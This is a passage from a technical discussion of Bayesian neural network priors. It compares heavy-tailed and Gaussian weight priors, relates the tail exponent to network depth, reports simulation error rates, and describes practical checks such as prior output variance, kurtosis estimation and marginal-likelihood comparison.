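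When α is larger than β, the prior is too smooth, so some true coefficients are many times larger than their prior scale. Heavy tails help because they allow a few large coefficients while keeping the others small. At 16 times the scale, the density is lower than at zero by a factor of e^128 for the Gaussian, e^16 for the Laplace distribution and e^8 for p = 1/2.

Simulations with α = 2 and β = 1 agree well with the theory. The table gives the average error of the posterior mean and the depth L at which a Gaussian network has the same tail exponent, p = 2/L.

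| p | Depth with the same tail exponent | Error, n = 400 | Error, n = 4,000 | Ratio of errors | Ratio predicted by the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Heavier tails did not always reduce the error. With 400 observations, p = 1/4 did slightly worse than p = 1, and with 4,000, it did no better than p = 1/2.

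Agapiou and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of about n units can adapt to any smoothness up to 2 if its output weights have tail exponent p = 2/log n. For n = 4,000 observations, p is about 0.24, which is the tail exponent of a Gaussian network with about eight layers. They suggest that a shallow network with p = 2/L can serve as a summary of a Gaussian network of depth L. They call the link informal, know of no contraction results for oversized deep networks with purely Gaussian weights, and leave that case to future work.

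The benefit may well not carry over to deep Gaussian networks. The shallow network's weights are independent, so one can be large while the others stay small. In a deep Gaussian network, much of the heavy tail comes from a random scale that all the outputs share. That scale can correct a prior that is too narrow overall, but it cannot make a few coefficients large while keeping the rest small.

In a wide network, the tail exponent 2/L also applies only to extremely large outputs. In a deep linear network with L = 11, the density at 16 standard deviations is roughly e^27 times lower than at zero if the width m is 100, and e^73 times lower if m is 1,000. Widening the network therefore removes much of the advantage over the Gaussian for outputs of the size that matters here.

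In the simulations with shallow networks, part of the Gaussian prior's poor performance came from the choice of weight scale. With a scale that didn't depend on β, the error at n = 4,000 was 0.90 for Gaussian weights and 0.05 for p = 1/4. The best constant function has an error of about 0.93, so the Gaussian network had learned almost nothing. Its weights had a prior standard deviation of only about 0.005 at n = 400, and even less at n = 4,000. A scale that suits heavy tails can be far too small for Gaussian weights. Using β to choose the scale reduced the Gaussian error to 0.21, still well above the 0.04 for p = 1/4.

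The theorems about adaptation apply to posteriors that raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight. Agapiou and colleagues expect most of the theorems to hold for ordinary posteriors too. The cold posteriors of Wenzel and colleagues give the data more weight than ordinary posteriors do, so the theory does not explain why cold posteriors sometimes predict better.

### Checks for a particular network

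A practitioner can measure whether depth matters in a given case. The first three checks need only random draws from the prior, with no training.

On a sample of real inputs, each random network's outputs should vary around their average by roughly as much as the targets vary around their mean. Large variation in the average output between networks is much less serious. In a classifier, the class probabilities for individual images should not all be close to 0 or 1, and they should not all be equal.

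One test of the prior is to estimate the correlation c between the outputs for pairs of similar inputs and for pairs of unrelated inputs, then compare the values of 1 − c. If they are nearly equal, the prior hardly distinguishes near inputs from distant ones, and rescaling will not help. Wilson and Izmailov estimated their correlations from 100 draws, which for Gaussian outputs gives a standard error of about 0.02 at c = 0.9 but 0.1 at c = 0. For wide networks, the kernel recursion gives the correlations without sampling error.

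A sample of outputs gives an unreliable estimate of kurtosis when the tails are heavy, because most samples miss the rare outputs that dominate the fourth moment. For a ReLU network without biases, a better method is to record the mean squared signal in the last hidden layer at one fixed input for each draw of the weights. If V is the variance of the logarithm of this quantity across draws, the output kurtosis is about 3e^V. A thousand draws are enough to estimate V to within about 5%. If V is below 0.05, the kurtosis is within about 5% of the Gaussian value of 3, though the joint distribution of outputs over many inputs can be further from Gaussian.

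One way to test this argument is to fit networks of at least two depths to the same data, with the same likelihood and the same prior variance around the average output, and compare their predictions and uncertainty on held-out inputs, including some unlike the training data. For wide networks, the Gaussian process formulas give the predictions directly. Finite networks require posterior sampling, preferably at temperature T = 1 and without data augmentation.

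Because of sampling error, repeated runs with the same network and prior can predict different classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Izmailov and colleagues, one such run chose the same class as the combined predictions of two others for 94% of test images. If networks of two depths agree about as often as repeated runs at one depth, the choice between those depths has no detectable effect on the predicted classes.

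For very small data sets, the rejection sampling of Hron and colleagues also measures how well each prior fits the data, because the fraction of accepted draws is proportional to the marginal likelihood. In their experiment, the sampler accepted 3,187 draws at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000, so the marginal likelihood was 2.7 times higher for the wider network. They kept the depth fixed, but comparing the counts at two depths would show which prior fits the data better and by how much.
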